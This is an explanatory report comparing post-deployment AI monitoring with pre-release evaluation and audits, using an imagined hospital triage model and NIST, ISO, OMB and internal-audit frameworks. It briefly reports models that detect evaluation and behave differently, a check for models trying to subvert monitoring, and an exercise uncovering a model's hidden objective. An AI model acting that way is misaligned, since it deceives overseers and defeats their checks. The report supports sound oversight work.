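# Post-deployment monitoring in AI risk management, and how it differs from audits and pre-release evaluations

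## What monitoring, evaluation and audit are

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated or continuous measurement of an AI system, its users and its effects once the system is in real use. Organisations that manage AI risks usually combine it with pre-release evaluation and audits. Pre-release evaluation tests a model or system before anyone uses it, and the results inform the decision whether to release it. An audit is a documented examination against stated criteria by someone independent of the work being examined, and it ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. All three can involve the same measurements on the same system, which is one reason why companies, regulators and researchers define the boundaries between them differently.

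### A triage model in a hospital

Suppose that a hospital buys a model for its emergency department. From each arriving patient's age, complaint and vital signs, the model computes the chance that the patient will need intensive care within a day, and nurses see the patients with high scores first. The company that built the model is its developer. The hospital, which puts it to use, is the operator. (The hospital and its figures are imaginary.)

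Before the model goes live, the hospital's data team runs it on the records of 40,000 past visits whose outcomes are known. In 800 of these visits, the patient went to intensive care. The team decided before the test that the model must flag at least 90% of those 800 patients and no more than 15% of the others. The model flags 736 of the 800, or 92%, and 12% of the others, so the hospital puts it into use.

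From then on, an analyst in the department tracks the model every week. About 1,000 patients arrive each week, and about 20 of them go on to intensive care. Twenty cases are too few to tell a real decline from bad luck, so the analyst pools four weeks of data at a time and raises an alarm if the model has flagged fewer than 85% of the intensive-care patients. Some signals are useful sooner, such as how often nurses overrule the score or whether one of the vital signs has stopped arriving. In March, the four-week figure falls to 65 out of 80, or 81%. If the model were still catching 92% of cases, chance alone would produce a figure that low less than once in 500 such periods. The analyst investigates and finds that new charting software stores some breathing rates in a field the model does not use. The hospital suspends the scores until the developer has repaired the link.

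Once a year, an outside reviewer who had no part in building, buying or running the model checks it against the hospital's written policy and the law. The reviewer reads the report of the original test, reruns the model on a sample of records, and inspects the weekly tracking to see whether it was done every week, whether the analyst set the 85% limit before the figures came in, and what happened in March. Suppose the reviewer finds six weeks with no figures and an alarm in August that nobody followed up. These are faults in the tracking, not the model, and the reviewer records both as breaches of the hospital's policy but concludes that the hospital otherwise meets its rules. The report goes to the board, which appoints a second analyst.

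| | Pre-release evaluation | Monitoring | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before the model goes live | Every week while it is in use | Once a year |
| Who does it | The hospital's data team | An analyst in the department | An outside reviewer |
| Against what standard | A requirement fixed before the test | An expected range with an alarm limit | Hospital policy and the law |
| On what evidence | Past records with known outcomes | Live data, and outcomes as they arrive | Samples of records, plus the test and tracking reports |
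| What it produces | A test result | A running series of figures, and alarms | Findings and a conclusion |
| What decision follows | Release the model or hold it back | Carry on, repair or suspend | Correct the faults; rely on the hospital's checks or not |

Timing is the least reliable of the six differences, though people tend to name it first. The hospital could repeat the 40,000-record test after every software update, or bring in the reviewer before launch. Who does the work matters more. The analyst helps to run the system and may find it awkward to report that it has failed. The reviewer does not have that problem, but sees the department for only a few days a year.

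The standards also differ in kind. An audit needs criteria to reach a conclusion, but monitoring can be useful without a pass mark, since an analyst who sees the number of flagged patients double overnight will look into it whatever the policy says. The evidence differs too, because the 40,000 old records describe patients whom nurses sorted without the model's help, whereas live use of the model changes the outcomes that the analyst counts. If a high score leads to early treatment and the treatment prevents intensive care, a correct warning appears in the data as a false alarm.

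Of the three, an audit produces the most formal result. *Assessing AI* (Miranda Bogen, 2025) describes an example from the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The largest platforms and search engines must undergo an independent audit every year, and the auditor must give one of three verdicts: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the verdict is "positive", the report must suggest improvements and a time frame for making them. Weekly tracking produces neither a verdict nor recommendations, so an outsider who read only the analyst's figures would have to assess them alone.

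### The standard definitions

Most of the formal vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its ISO 9000 standard defines terms for quality management. The 2015 edition, which ISO's *Quality management — Fundamentals and vocabulary* (2026) replaced, defined monitoring as determining the status of a system, process, product, service or activity. According to the notes in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Monitoring* entry, which reproduces the definition, monitoring can involve checking, supervising or critically observing, and generally takes place at different stages or times. The agency also lists a 2024 asset management standard with nearly the same core wording.

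That definition is very broad because it doesn't restrict who does the work or require criteria or a conclusion. It covers both the hospital's weekly count and a nurse's habit of glancing at the scores at the start of each shift.

The definition of an audit is much tighter. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), also called ISO 19011, describes an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. The criteria are requirements, which can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria, and it indicates conformity or nonconformity. The audit conclusion is the overall result after the auditor has considered all the findings and the purpose of the audit.

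An independent auditor can work for the organisation being audited. A note in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* entry, again from the ISO vocabulary, requires only that auditors are not responsible for what they audit. ISO accordingly recognises first-party audits, which an organisation conducts on itself, second-party audits by customers and other interested parties, and third-party audits by certification bodies or regulators. The hospital could therefore have used its own internal audit office, provided that the office was not involved in the triage model. Under the 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines, auditors should be independent only "wherever practicable", and small organisations might not achieve this fully. According to the same edition, auditors work from samples because an audit has limited time and resources, so how far anyone can trust the conclusion depends on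 how well the auditor chose the sample.

In the United States, the usual reference is voluntary guidance on AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST groups the various checks under the term "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. A triage model could pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, it met every figure in the purchase contract but the contract left out requirements for children. NIST places TEVV throughout a system's life, so monitoring counts as measurement that continues after release. Since Executive Order 14434 of autumn 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI, and NIST's centre for AI standards, CAISI, has become CAISSI.

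These definitions overlap, and some of the overlap comes from the standards themselves. According to ISO, auditors can obtain objective evidence by observation, measurement or test, so the reviewer who reruns the triage model on a sample of records is carrying out a test as part of an audit. The data team that repeats its original test six months after launch is using an evaluation method for monitoring. The word "evaluation" also varies in scope between documents. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the international standard for organisations that develop or use AI, has a chapter titled "Performance evaluation", with monitoring and internal audit as separate parts of it. An AI laboratory that announces an "evaluation" usually means something far narrower, a set of tests on a model.

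The technique used seldom determines whether an activity is monitoring, evaluation or audit. A hospital's analyst and its auditor can run the same script on the same records, but they differ in their relation to the model, the criteria they apply and what others may conclude from the result.

### The dispute over the word "audit"

ISO's definition of "audit" binds only people who follow ISO's standards, and others use the word more loosely. In the 2025 talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, counted two or perhaps three meanings among that day's speakers. These ranged from checks built into computer chips to the verification of company practices. Bogen would have liked auditing to mean "independent verification of a specific fact pattern", but conceded that it often does not.

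Because of this confusion, people who agree that audits are important may discover late in the drafting of a law that some of them meant audits of the most advanced general models, while others meant audits of the simple classifiers that sort job applications. Bogen also warned that vague requirements encourage box-ticking, where a company can truthfully report that it audits its systems even though nobody has looked for the serious risks.

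"Red-teaming", the practice of attacking a system to provoke bad outputs, has the same defect. Some people use the term for an open-ended search for unforeseen harms, and others for a test of one particular safeguard. According to Bogen, the open-ended search needs a wide mix of testers with few constraints, while the safeguard test may work better with specialists who follow a set protocol. A law that requires red-teaming without specifying which kind lets the company choose.

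Bogen's team looked at what was probably hundreds of assessment efforts in industry, academia and government, and proposed to sort them by two properties instead of by name. One is scope. Bogen divides it into four bands:

- Exploratory work looks for harms without a fixed list.
- Structured work goes through a set catalogue of harms, such as a human rights impact assessment.
- Focused work takes up a single harm in depth, for instance a system's effect on elections.
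- Specific work measures one defined quantity or checks one defined claim.

In one example of exploratory work, the developers of a healthcare AI system and a group of social scientists ran an open-ended study of what happened when a hospital adopted it. They found that much depended on nurses, who interpreted the system's recommendations and passed them on. A test on past records would not have shown that. Critics complain that exploratory work often lacks sound sampling or experimental controls, and an organisation that explores its own product can avoid topics that would embarrass it. A specific measurement is easier to defend and can trigger a definite action, but people who choose a metric too early may miss the harm that matters.

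The other property is independence, by which Bogen means how little control the organisation under assessment has over the questions and the publication of the answers. The least independent assessments are done by the people who built the system. In the middle are those done by a reasonably disinterested party, such as an internal audit team or a contractor with limits on what it can disclose. The most independent are done by outsiders who have no contract and are free to publish whatever they find. More independent assessments are more credible, but the assessors tend to have less access. An outsider may lack the technical details needed to verify a claim, or the logs that would show whether the company's data are accurate. In the hospital example, the analyst has little independence but can see every log, whereas an outside newspaper would see none of them.

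Specificity and independence can vary more or less separately. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a particular measure of bias. Bogen rates these audits as highly specific and medium to high in independence, which makes them useful for comparing employers but poor at finding forms of discrimination that nobody has yet defined. When a company lets its own staff attack a model freely before release, the testing is broad in scope but low in independence. It can still catch a problem early enough to fix it before release, which an outside audit after release cannot do.

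ForHumanity, an organisation that writes audit criteria for AI, wants to restore a strict meaning of "audit". ForHumanity (2021) complained that people in AI ethics were using the word for any in-depth examination of an algorithm, and that this misled the public and the algorithms' owners. It would reserve the word for the practice that developed in financial services, with its established principles, and would distinguish audit from assurance and assessment by the roles of independence and liability. Most AI "audits" leave out liability, whereas a financial auditor who signs a false statement can be held liable for it.

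The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar position. Its *Independent Evaluations* described independence as foundational to auditing in other fields and added that evaluations "styled as audits" would need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. However, NTIA did not want everything opened to outsiders, because firms often keep their internal evaluations private and pressure to expose them could make firms less rigorous in examining themselves.

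Others would apply the term "audit" more broadly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cites an argument by Mökander and colleagues that conformity assessment is a form of auditing, even though the EU's AI Act does not call it that. Conformity assessment is the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold.

Bogen's scheme is more useful for choosing a method, because it starts from the purpose and works for any activity, whatever it is called. The strict sense of "audit" is more useful for telling audit apart from monitoring, because it requires independence and stated criteria, which the hospital's weekly tracking lacks. Under the loose sense, the analyst could rename the tracking an audit without changing anything about it. However, the strict sense excludes a good deal of valuable outside work, such as investigations by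 journalists and academics that have no agreed criteria.

### Four positions

Even if everyone agreed on what "audit" means, they could still disagree about how audits should relate to the monitoring done between them. NIST listed that relationship among its open questions in March 2026, and there are four competing positions on it.

- In NIST's approach, monitoring is evaluation continued after release, with the same kinds of measurement moved into real conditions.
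- Bank supervisors and professional auditors regard monitoring as the operator's own safeguard, and audit as the independent check that the safeguard works.
- EU product law and medical-device regulation make monitoring a legal duty that a provider owes for as long as its product is on the market.
- A number of researchers and public-interest advocates hold that outsiders should share in the scrutiny continuously, because occasional audits leave the operator alone with the evidence for most of the year.

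## Monitoring as evaluation continued after release: the NIST approach

NIST treats monitoring as testing that continues after a system goes into use. It set out this view in the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, which it released on 26 January 2023 under a law that Congress passed in 2020. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. They can adopt all of it or just the parts that suit them.

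### The four functions

In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the guide, risk management has four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and runs through the other three.
- Map establishes the context, such as what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect.
- Measure covers the testing, benchmarking and monitoring of the risks found under Map.
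- Manage covers decisions about those risks, including which to treat first, how to respond to incidents and when to switch a system off.

Each function has numbered subcategories that describe outcomes an organisation should reach. They are not a checklist and have no fixed order, although NIST expects most users to set up their governance first and then start with Map. For the hospital's triage model, Map would include recording that the model is for patients arriving at the emergency department and that nurses act on its scores. Both the test on 40,000 old records and the weekly count of flagged patients belong to Measure, because NIST recommends testing AI systems before deployment and "regularly while in operation".

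Ten of the subcategories matter most after release. The hospital examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from NIST.

| Subcategory | Outcome | In the triage hospital |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.5 | The organisation plans how it will monitor and review its own risk management, who will do so and how often | The hospital decides who checks that the weekly tracking takes place |
| MEASURE 1.3 | Internal experts who were not front-line developers, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments | A statistician from another department goes over the test and the weekly figures |
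| MEASURE 2.4 | Staff monitor the system's functionality and behaviour in production | The analyst counts how many intensive-care patients the model flagged |
| MEASURE 3.1 | The organisation regularly identifies and tracks known, unanticipated and emerging risks | The analyst keeps a log of new problems, such as the misplaced breathing rates |
| MEASURE 3.2 | It considers how to track risks that current techniques measure badly | Nurses write short accounts of cases in which the score seemed to mislead them |
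| MEASURE 3.3 | Users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and the reports feed into the metrics | Patients can complain about a long wait, and the analyst counts the complaints |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Named people have the means to override or switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use | The hospital suspends the scores in March |
| MANAGE 4.1 | A monitoring plan is in operation, with provisions for user input, override, incident response, recovery and decommissioning | The plan gives the 85% alarm limit and names the person who must act on it |
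| MANAGE 4.2 | Updates to the system include measurable improvements | The developer's repair adds a warning for missing vital signs |
| MANAGE 4.3 | The organisation tells affected people about incidents and errors, and documents its response | The hospital informs the nurses and the patients concerned about the March fault |

Measuring a live system therefore falls under Measure, while the monitoring plan, the override, the incident response and the shutdown fall under Manage. In March, finding that the model had caught only 81% of cases was part of Measure, and suspending the scores was part of Manage. The distinction helps to locate failures. When an alarm went off in August and nobody followed it up, the hospital had met MEASURE 2.4, because the analyst had the figure, but its monitoring plan had failed under MANAGE 4.1.

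Unlike the rest, GOVERN 1.5 is about reviewing the organisation's risk management rather than the AI system. Such a review could have revealed the six weeks with no figures, which no measurement of the model would have shown. It is similar to what the hospital's outside reviewer did, except that the hospital could assign a GOVERN 1.5 review to anyone, including the analyst's own manager.

NIST also publishes a companion Playbook with suggested actions for each subcategory. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, sorts the actions for the Measure function. Those for MEASURE 2.4 show most clearly how NIST connects monitoring to testing. The Playbook suggests that organisations document how each metric in production differs from its value in pre-release tests, set alerts for when incoming data or the system's predictions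 differ from those in the tests, and check outputs against correct answers as these become available. To separate real changes from noise, it suggests standard statistical tools such as confidence intervals and control limits, which mark the range within which a figure normally varies, as the hospital's 85% alarm does.

NIST's scheme does not treat audit as a separate activity. An auditor's test of a live system is one more measurement, and independence is a characteristic of the person who carries it out. The word "audit" does not appear in the Core. The nearest terms are the "independent assessors" of MEASURE 1.3 and "independent review", which NIST recommends as a way to improve testing and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. The Playbook does use the word, but in narrower senses. It advises organisations to keep audit logs, so that errors can be traced later, and to "track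 and audit" whether their own lines of communication and accountability roles are effective. The international management standard for AI, by comparison, gives internal audit a separate part next to monitoring.

NIST has since supplemented the framework with profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or setting. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) came out on 26 July 2024. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the profile helps organisations identify the risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions for managing them. It therefore adds detail to the four functions without changing what each one covers. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

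In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST reports that a revised version is in progress but gives no date for it. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last edited on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name. The deletions would mostly affect parts of the framework that don't deal with monitoring, such as GOVERN 3 on workforce diversity. None of the ten subcategories in the table mentions the three subjects, so the treatment of monitoring could stay the same unless NIST makes wider changes.

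### What practitioners told NIST

The framework describes outcomes and lets organisations choose the methods. In 2025 NIST's centre for AI standards investigated how far those methods existed, and in March 2026 it published the results as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report defines the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters "at least partial working operation". It defines monitoring as any type of measurement during that period, continuous or not, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection.

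This definition is very broad. If the triage hospital first tried the model on the night shift alone, any measurement of that trial would already count as monitoring. But the definition covers only the system and the components that directly interact with it, not wider matters such as how many companies have adopted AI. It also excludes everything before the system is in working operation, although NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends monitoring AI agents during training and evaluation too.

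Rao and colleagues give several reasons for measuring after release. Most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce all the ways people will use a system. Generative models can respond differently to identical inputs, so a good test result does not guarantee the same result later. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. They conclude, in the clearest statement of NIST's position, that organisations need to repeat their testing, evaluation, verification and validation after deployment.

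The study combined workshops with a literature review. The research team started with 23 papers and drafted monitoring categories, partly by using three language models to generate categories from the abstracts. In April and May 2025, the team held three online workshops. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third, for members of the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 people. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme. The team also sorted excerpts from the literature, which had grown to 87 papers by the cut-off in June 2025.

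This kind of study is good for collecting problems but can't show how common they are. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and a difficulty raised by one person can appear beside one shared by half the room. The paper's stated main contribution is therefore to document challenges and report experts' views. It doesn't tell organisations how to monitor.

They divide monitoring into six categories, which they admit overlap in places.

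| Category | Question | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting when a model has become stale |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Measuring downtime during particular types of task |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | Tracking how well people and AI perform together over time |
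| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Checking whether a model tries to subvert the monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to regulations and directives? | Checking that people use a model within its developer's acceptable use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Looking for side effects on people outside the system |

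The triage hospital covers only some of these. Its weekly count is functionality monitoring, the check for missing vital signs is mainly operational, and the record of how often nurses overrule the score falls under human factors. Nobody at the hospital watches for attacks, so a security fault could go unnoticed even if the weekly figures were perfect.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored. Participants wanted to know how people change their behaviour once they rely on a system, and who its users are, since the stakes differ between doctors and children. Asking users directly has problems, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who respond tend to be unhappy.

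The kind of difficulty also varies. With functionality, practitioners mostly know what they want to measure but struggle with how to measure it, for instance because performance drifts or correct answers are missing. With compliance, they are less sure what to look for. Large-scale impacts present both problems. A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any individual case, which is what an incident report usually describes.

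### Five shared obstacles

Other obstacles arise in every category, and Rao and colleagues sort them into five groups: trusted methods and tools, visibility, the pace of change, incentives and culture, and resources.

Participants reported a lack of standards for monitoring methods. They were often unsure what to measure, which commercial tools had been assessed, and what to do when they found an anomaly. Standard tools are hard to build because the right metrics depend on the use. The analyst's count of intensive-care patients, for example, would be useless for a chatbot that answers tax questions. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, because the logs that would reveal a fault may contain users' personal information.

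Visibility is poor because the information is scattered. A developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the operator tracks this and reports it, and the operator often can't examine the model's training data or internal workings. Rao and colleagues cite an example from Shah and colleagues in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Privacy law and commitments to business customers can prevent companies from sharing logs even when they want to. Employers may also be unaware of AI services their staff use through personal accounts.

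Monitoring plans go out of date because AI changes quickly. Vendors add features to products that an organisation already uses, and someone has to work out how to monitor each feature before it goes live. As the number of users grows, human reviewers can't keep up with the volume. Participants asked how to combine human review with language models that judge other models' output, but had no settled answer.

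Organisations often have weak incentives to monitor. Customers may be unwilling to pay for monitoring, and companies have little reason to report incidents that could expose them to legal claims. Even a willing organisation can track the wrong thing. Participants mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to improve it, and the streetlight effect, where people search wherever data are easy to get. Internal procedures can also deter monitoring. For example, a researcher may wait months for permission to run a field study. One participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

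The last group is resources. Monitoring takes money, computing power and staff, and it costs more if people have to check the outputs or if AI agents work on long tasks. Baker and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, expect that developers may have to accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models so that agents can still be monitored. Qualified staff are also scarce. An organisation without them may choose the wrong targets and become overconfident because the figures look good.

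Several of these obstacles are worse for monitoring than for tests before release. A laboratory pays for a pre-release test once, while monitoring costs continue for as long as the system runs. The laboratory also chooses its own test data, but much of the information needed for monitoring belongs to someone else. The workshops suggest that much of the work after release is new, although the phrase "continued evaluation" can make it sound like a repeat of earlier tests.

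### The open question about audits

Rao and colleagues also list questions on which the field has no consensus. These include who should monitor, who must fix problems after an incident, how often to monitor ("Does continuous really mean continuous?", one participant asked), whether the effort should depend on the level of risk, and which metrics can carry over from pre-release tests.

Three questions fall under the heading of purpose: what role monitoring plays in overall risk management, how its results can be useful more broadly (for example, in incident reporting), and how it relates to auditing. A workshop participant put the last one more simply, asking, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" Rao and colleagues record the question without answering it. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of 9 March 2026, includes it in a short selection of open questions.

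NIST's definition makes it hard to distinguish monitoring from auditing because it leaves out the features that set an audit apart. The outside reviewer's rerun of the triage model is part of an audit, but it is also monitoring because it measures a system in operation. The reviewer's reading of the weekly reports could count too, since the definition includes "information gathering". Under this definition, almost everything an auditor does to a live system is monitoring.

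Later work by NIST has not settled how responsibilities should be divided among developers, deployers and users. A workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published that November, lists clarifying those responsibilities as future work, along with monitoring and evidence collection.

### Duties for US agencies

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but US federal agencies have binding duties that follow the same sequence of testing, assessment and monitoring. These duties come from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025 to replace an earlier memorandum. It directs agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal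 basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it can't see the code, model or data, it can query the service and check the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. It must also complete and periodically update an impact assessment, which covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, and the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. After deployment, the agency must carry out "ongoing monitoring for performance and potential adverse impacts" (requirement quoted by the consultancy ML Strategies, 2025).

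Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and they meet certain other conditions. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The practices do not bind the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

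M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told other agencies how to apply it to hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM concluded that most uses of AI for evaluating applicants, writing job announcements and reviewing files before an offer are not high-impact. M-25-21 lists employment decisions among the uses presumed to be high-impact. But OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the output is generally not a principal basis for the decision.

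This interpretation matters because testing, impact assessment and monitoring are mandatory only for high-impact uses. An agency that classifies a tool as low-impact does not have to do any of the three, so it may never collect the data that would show whether the classification was right. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, gave the example of a tool that summarises candidates and makes recommendations about them. Such a tool could strongly influence who gets the job and still be exempt from the minimum practices. OPM's argument is reasonable if officials examine the evidence for themselves. Monitoring how often they depart from the AI's recommendation would be an obvious way to find out whether they do.

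An outside check has also been useful for classification. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, a watchdog within the agency, found that the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Monitoring the tools already on an agency's high-impact list would not have revealed that others were missing.

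### One activity or several?

The best argument for treating testing and monitoring as one activity is that their results are more informative together. The analyst at the triage hospital could see that 81% was a bad result because the model had scored 92% on the same measure before launch. If the data team had counted only patients who went to intensive care within twelve hours, and the analyst had counted those who went within a day, nobody could have told whether the score fell because the model got worse or because the definition changed. The Playbook's advice to compare each metric in production with the same metric in the earlier tests depends on defining the metric the same way both times.

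Monitoring also improves later testing. After the March fault, the data team knows to test the next version with some of the breathing rates missing, which it might not have thought of otherwise. Rao and colleagues cite Weidinger and colleagues, who describe such comparisons as an "evaluation feedback loop". If separate departments did the testing and the monitoring under separate rules, the people who write the tests might never learn what the March fault showed.

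Software updates are another reason to treat monitoring as continued evaluation. Each new version of a model needs a test before its release, but by then the hospital has been using the previous version for months. An organisation that measures throughout doesn't need to decide whether an update's test counts as pre-release or post-release work. NIST (2026) has also published a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating for the security of AI systems.

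These arguments establish that testing and monitoring should share definitions, data and staff where possible, but not that the same methods will work for both. Which metrics carry over is still one of NIST's open questions. The triage model's false-alarm rate may not carry over, because once nurses act on the scores, early treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

The more serious objection is that such a broad definition hides whether the people monitoring a system are independent of those responsible for it. Under AI 800-4, a developer's dashboard, the analyst's weekly count and the outside reviewer's rerun are all "monitoring". If a hospital tells its patients that it continuously monitors the triage model, they cannot tell whether the person checking the figures would suffer for reporting a bad one. The problem is acute in NIST's compliance category, which covers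 checking a system against laws, regulations and standards, as an auditor does under the ISO definition, but does not require independence. An organisation that checks its own compliance therefore falls into the same category as one that has an outsider do it.

The framework addresses independence in MEASURE 1.3, which applies it to the people who measure, at whatever stage they do so. Regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. According to the list that Winters and Fergusson compiled, the Playbook also recommends using separate testing teams, checking whether people in oversight roles have enough independence and resources to do the job, and checking whether the testing process gives people an incentive to identify risks. This arrangement could reveal problems sooner than an annual audit. A statistician from another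 department who checked the triage figures every month would have seen the August alarm within weeks, while an outside reviewer might arrive long afterwards.

MEASURE 1.3 is a weak substitute for an audit, though. Its "and/or" wording allows the assessor to be a colleague who did not build the model, so no outsider has to see the figures. That is roughly the independence of a first-party audit under ISO's rules. The assessors need only be "involved", and the subcategory doesn't give them criteria to apply or require them to reach a conclusion. The hospital's board would have the statistician's comments but would have to decide for itself how far to rely on them. M-25-21 is firmer, since it requires agencies to set up an independent review of high-impact uses. But that review takes place before an official accepts the risk, which is too early to reveal that an analyst later stopped recording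 the weekly figures.

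## Monitoring as the operator's job, audit as the independent check

Bank supervisors and internal auditors distinguish monitoring, validation and audit by who does the work. The people who run a model monitor it, a separate group validates it, and auditors judge whether both do their work properly. NIST addresses the assessor's independence in one subcategory among many, but this division depends on it. Banks divided work on ordinary statistical models this way for years before regulators wrote rules for AI.

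### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, calls its version the Three Lines Model. The first line is the managers and staff who deliver an organisation's products or services and own the risks involved. The second line, which usually includes the risk and compliance departments, provides specialist expertise to help them manage those risks, and monitors and challenges how they do so. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance about the work of the other two.

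In the triage hospital, the emergency department, including the analyst who tracks the model every week, would be the first line. A clinical safety office that reviewed and questioned the analyst's figures would be the second line, and the hospital's internal audit office would be the third. A small hospital might give the first two roles to the same person. The IIA allows this because the lines are roles rather than departments.

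The IIA is much stricter about the independence of internal audit. Second-line staff may report directly to the board, and the law requires this at some regulated financial institutions. The IIA still regards them as "never fully independent from management", because their monitoring and advice feed into management's decisions. Internal auditors don't make those decisions, and they decline to give assurance on work they were responsible for until recently, so an auditor who ran the hospital's weekly tracking in spring could not audit it in autumn. According to the Chartered IIA's *New lines*, if internal auditors take on first- or second-line work, someone else must provide independent assurance about it.

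The Journal of Accountancy's *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update* lists the original "three lines of defense" as management control, the monitoring of risks and controls, and independent assurance, in that order. Monitoring therefore belonged mainly to the second line. The IIA published its latest statement on the model on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the statement as having operational staff monitor the performance of their own processes, while second-line specialists monitor, challenge and carry out targeted reviews.

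In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks objects that the second line now includes almost anyone. Finance, information security and quality assurance staff all offer expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, and many of them also run processes. Marks would prefer to limit the second line to people who provide assurance and report to management. The criticism is fair, although the breadth is not new, since the IIA's previous position paper had almost the same wording. A board told that "the second line monitors the model" still needs to ask whether those people helped build it and whether poor monitoring results would hurt them.

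### Continuous monitoring and continuous auditing

Monitoring and auditing can both consist of automated checks that run every night. The IIA's guidance on continuous auditing, first issued in 2005, distinguishes them by who is responsible. In continuous monitoring, management checks whether its own processes and safeguards are working and must fix them if they are not. Internal auditors carry out continuous auditing, using frequent automated tests to assess risks and safeguards, and they report the results without taking over the repairs.

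Suppose the hospital's analyst has a script that counts the flagged patients to detect faults in the model. Internal audit could write another script to check every night whether the count had run, whether anyone had changed the 85% limit, and whether someone had answered each alarm within two days. This second script would have revealed the missing weeks and the unanswered August alarm.

Under the same guidance, if management monitors well, auditors can test the monitoring and do less detailed checking of their own. If management monitors badly or not at all, they have to examine the underlying transactions themselves. One risk is that managers who know internal audit runs a good check every night may stop running theirs. The auditors would then be doing management's monitoring, and under the IIA's rule they could no longer give assurance on it.

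AI tools make this more likely. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for boards, suggests that AI could make internal audit a continuous function that provides real-time insights for decisions. It also describes systems that send alerts about risks nobody is monitoring. An auditor who tells managers about gaps in their monitoring is still auditing, but one who sends them daily alerts about the model itself has largely taken over the analyst's job. The newsletter cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals said that sharing responsibilities with the second line did not threaten audit's independence. The respondents were judging their own profession, so the survey is weak evidence that these arrangements are safe.

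### SR 11-7: monitoring as part of validation

In the United States, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, applied this division of work to banks' models. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as a credit score. A model could cause harm because it contained errors, or because it was sound but people used it for the wrong purpose.

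The main principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. They needed the incentive to find faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to make others act. Validation was the main way of providing this challenge, and it had three elements:

- To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators examined the model's design, assumptions and data, including whether the data resembled the bank's own customers.
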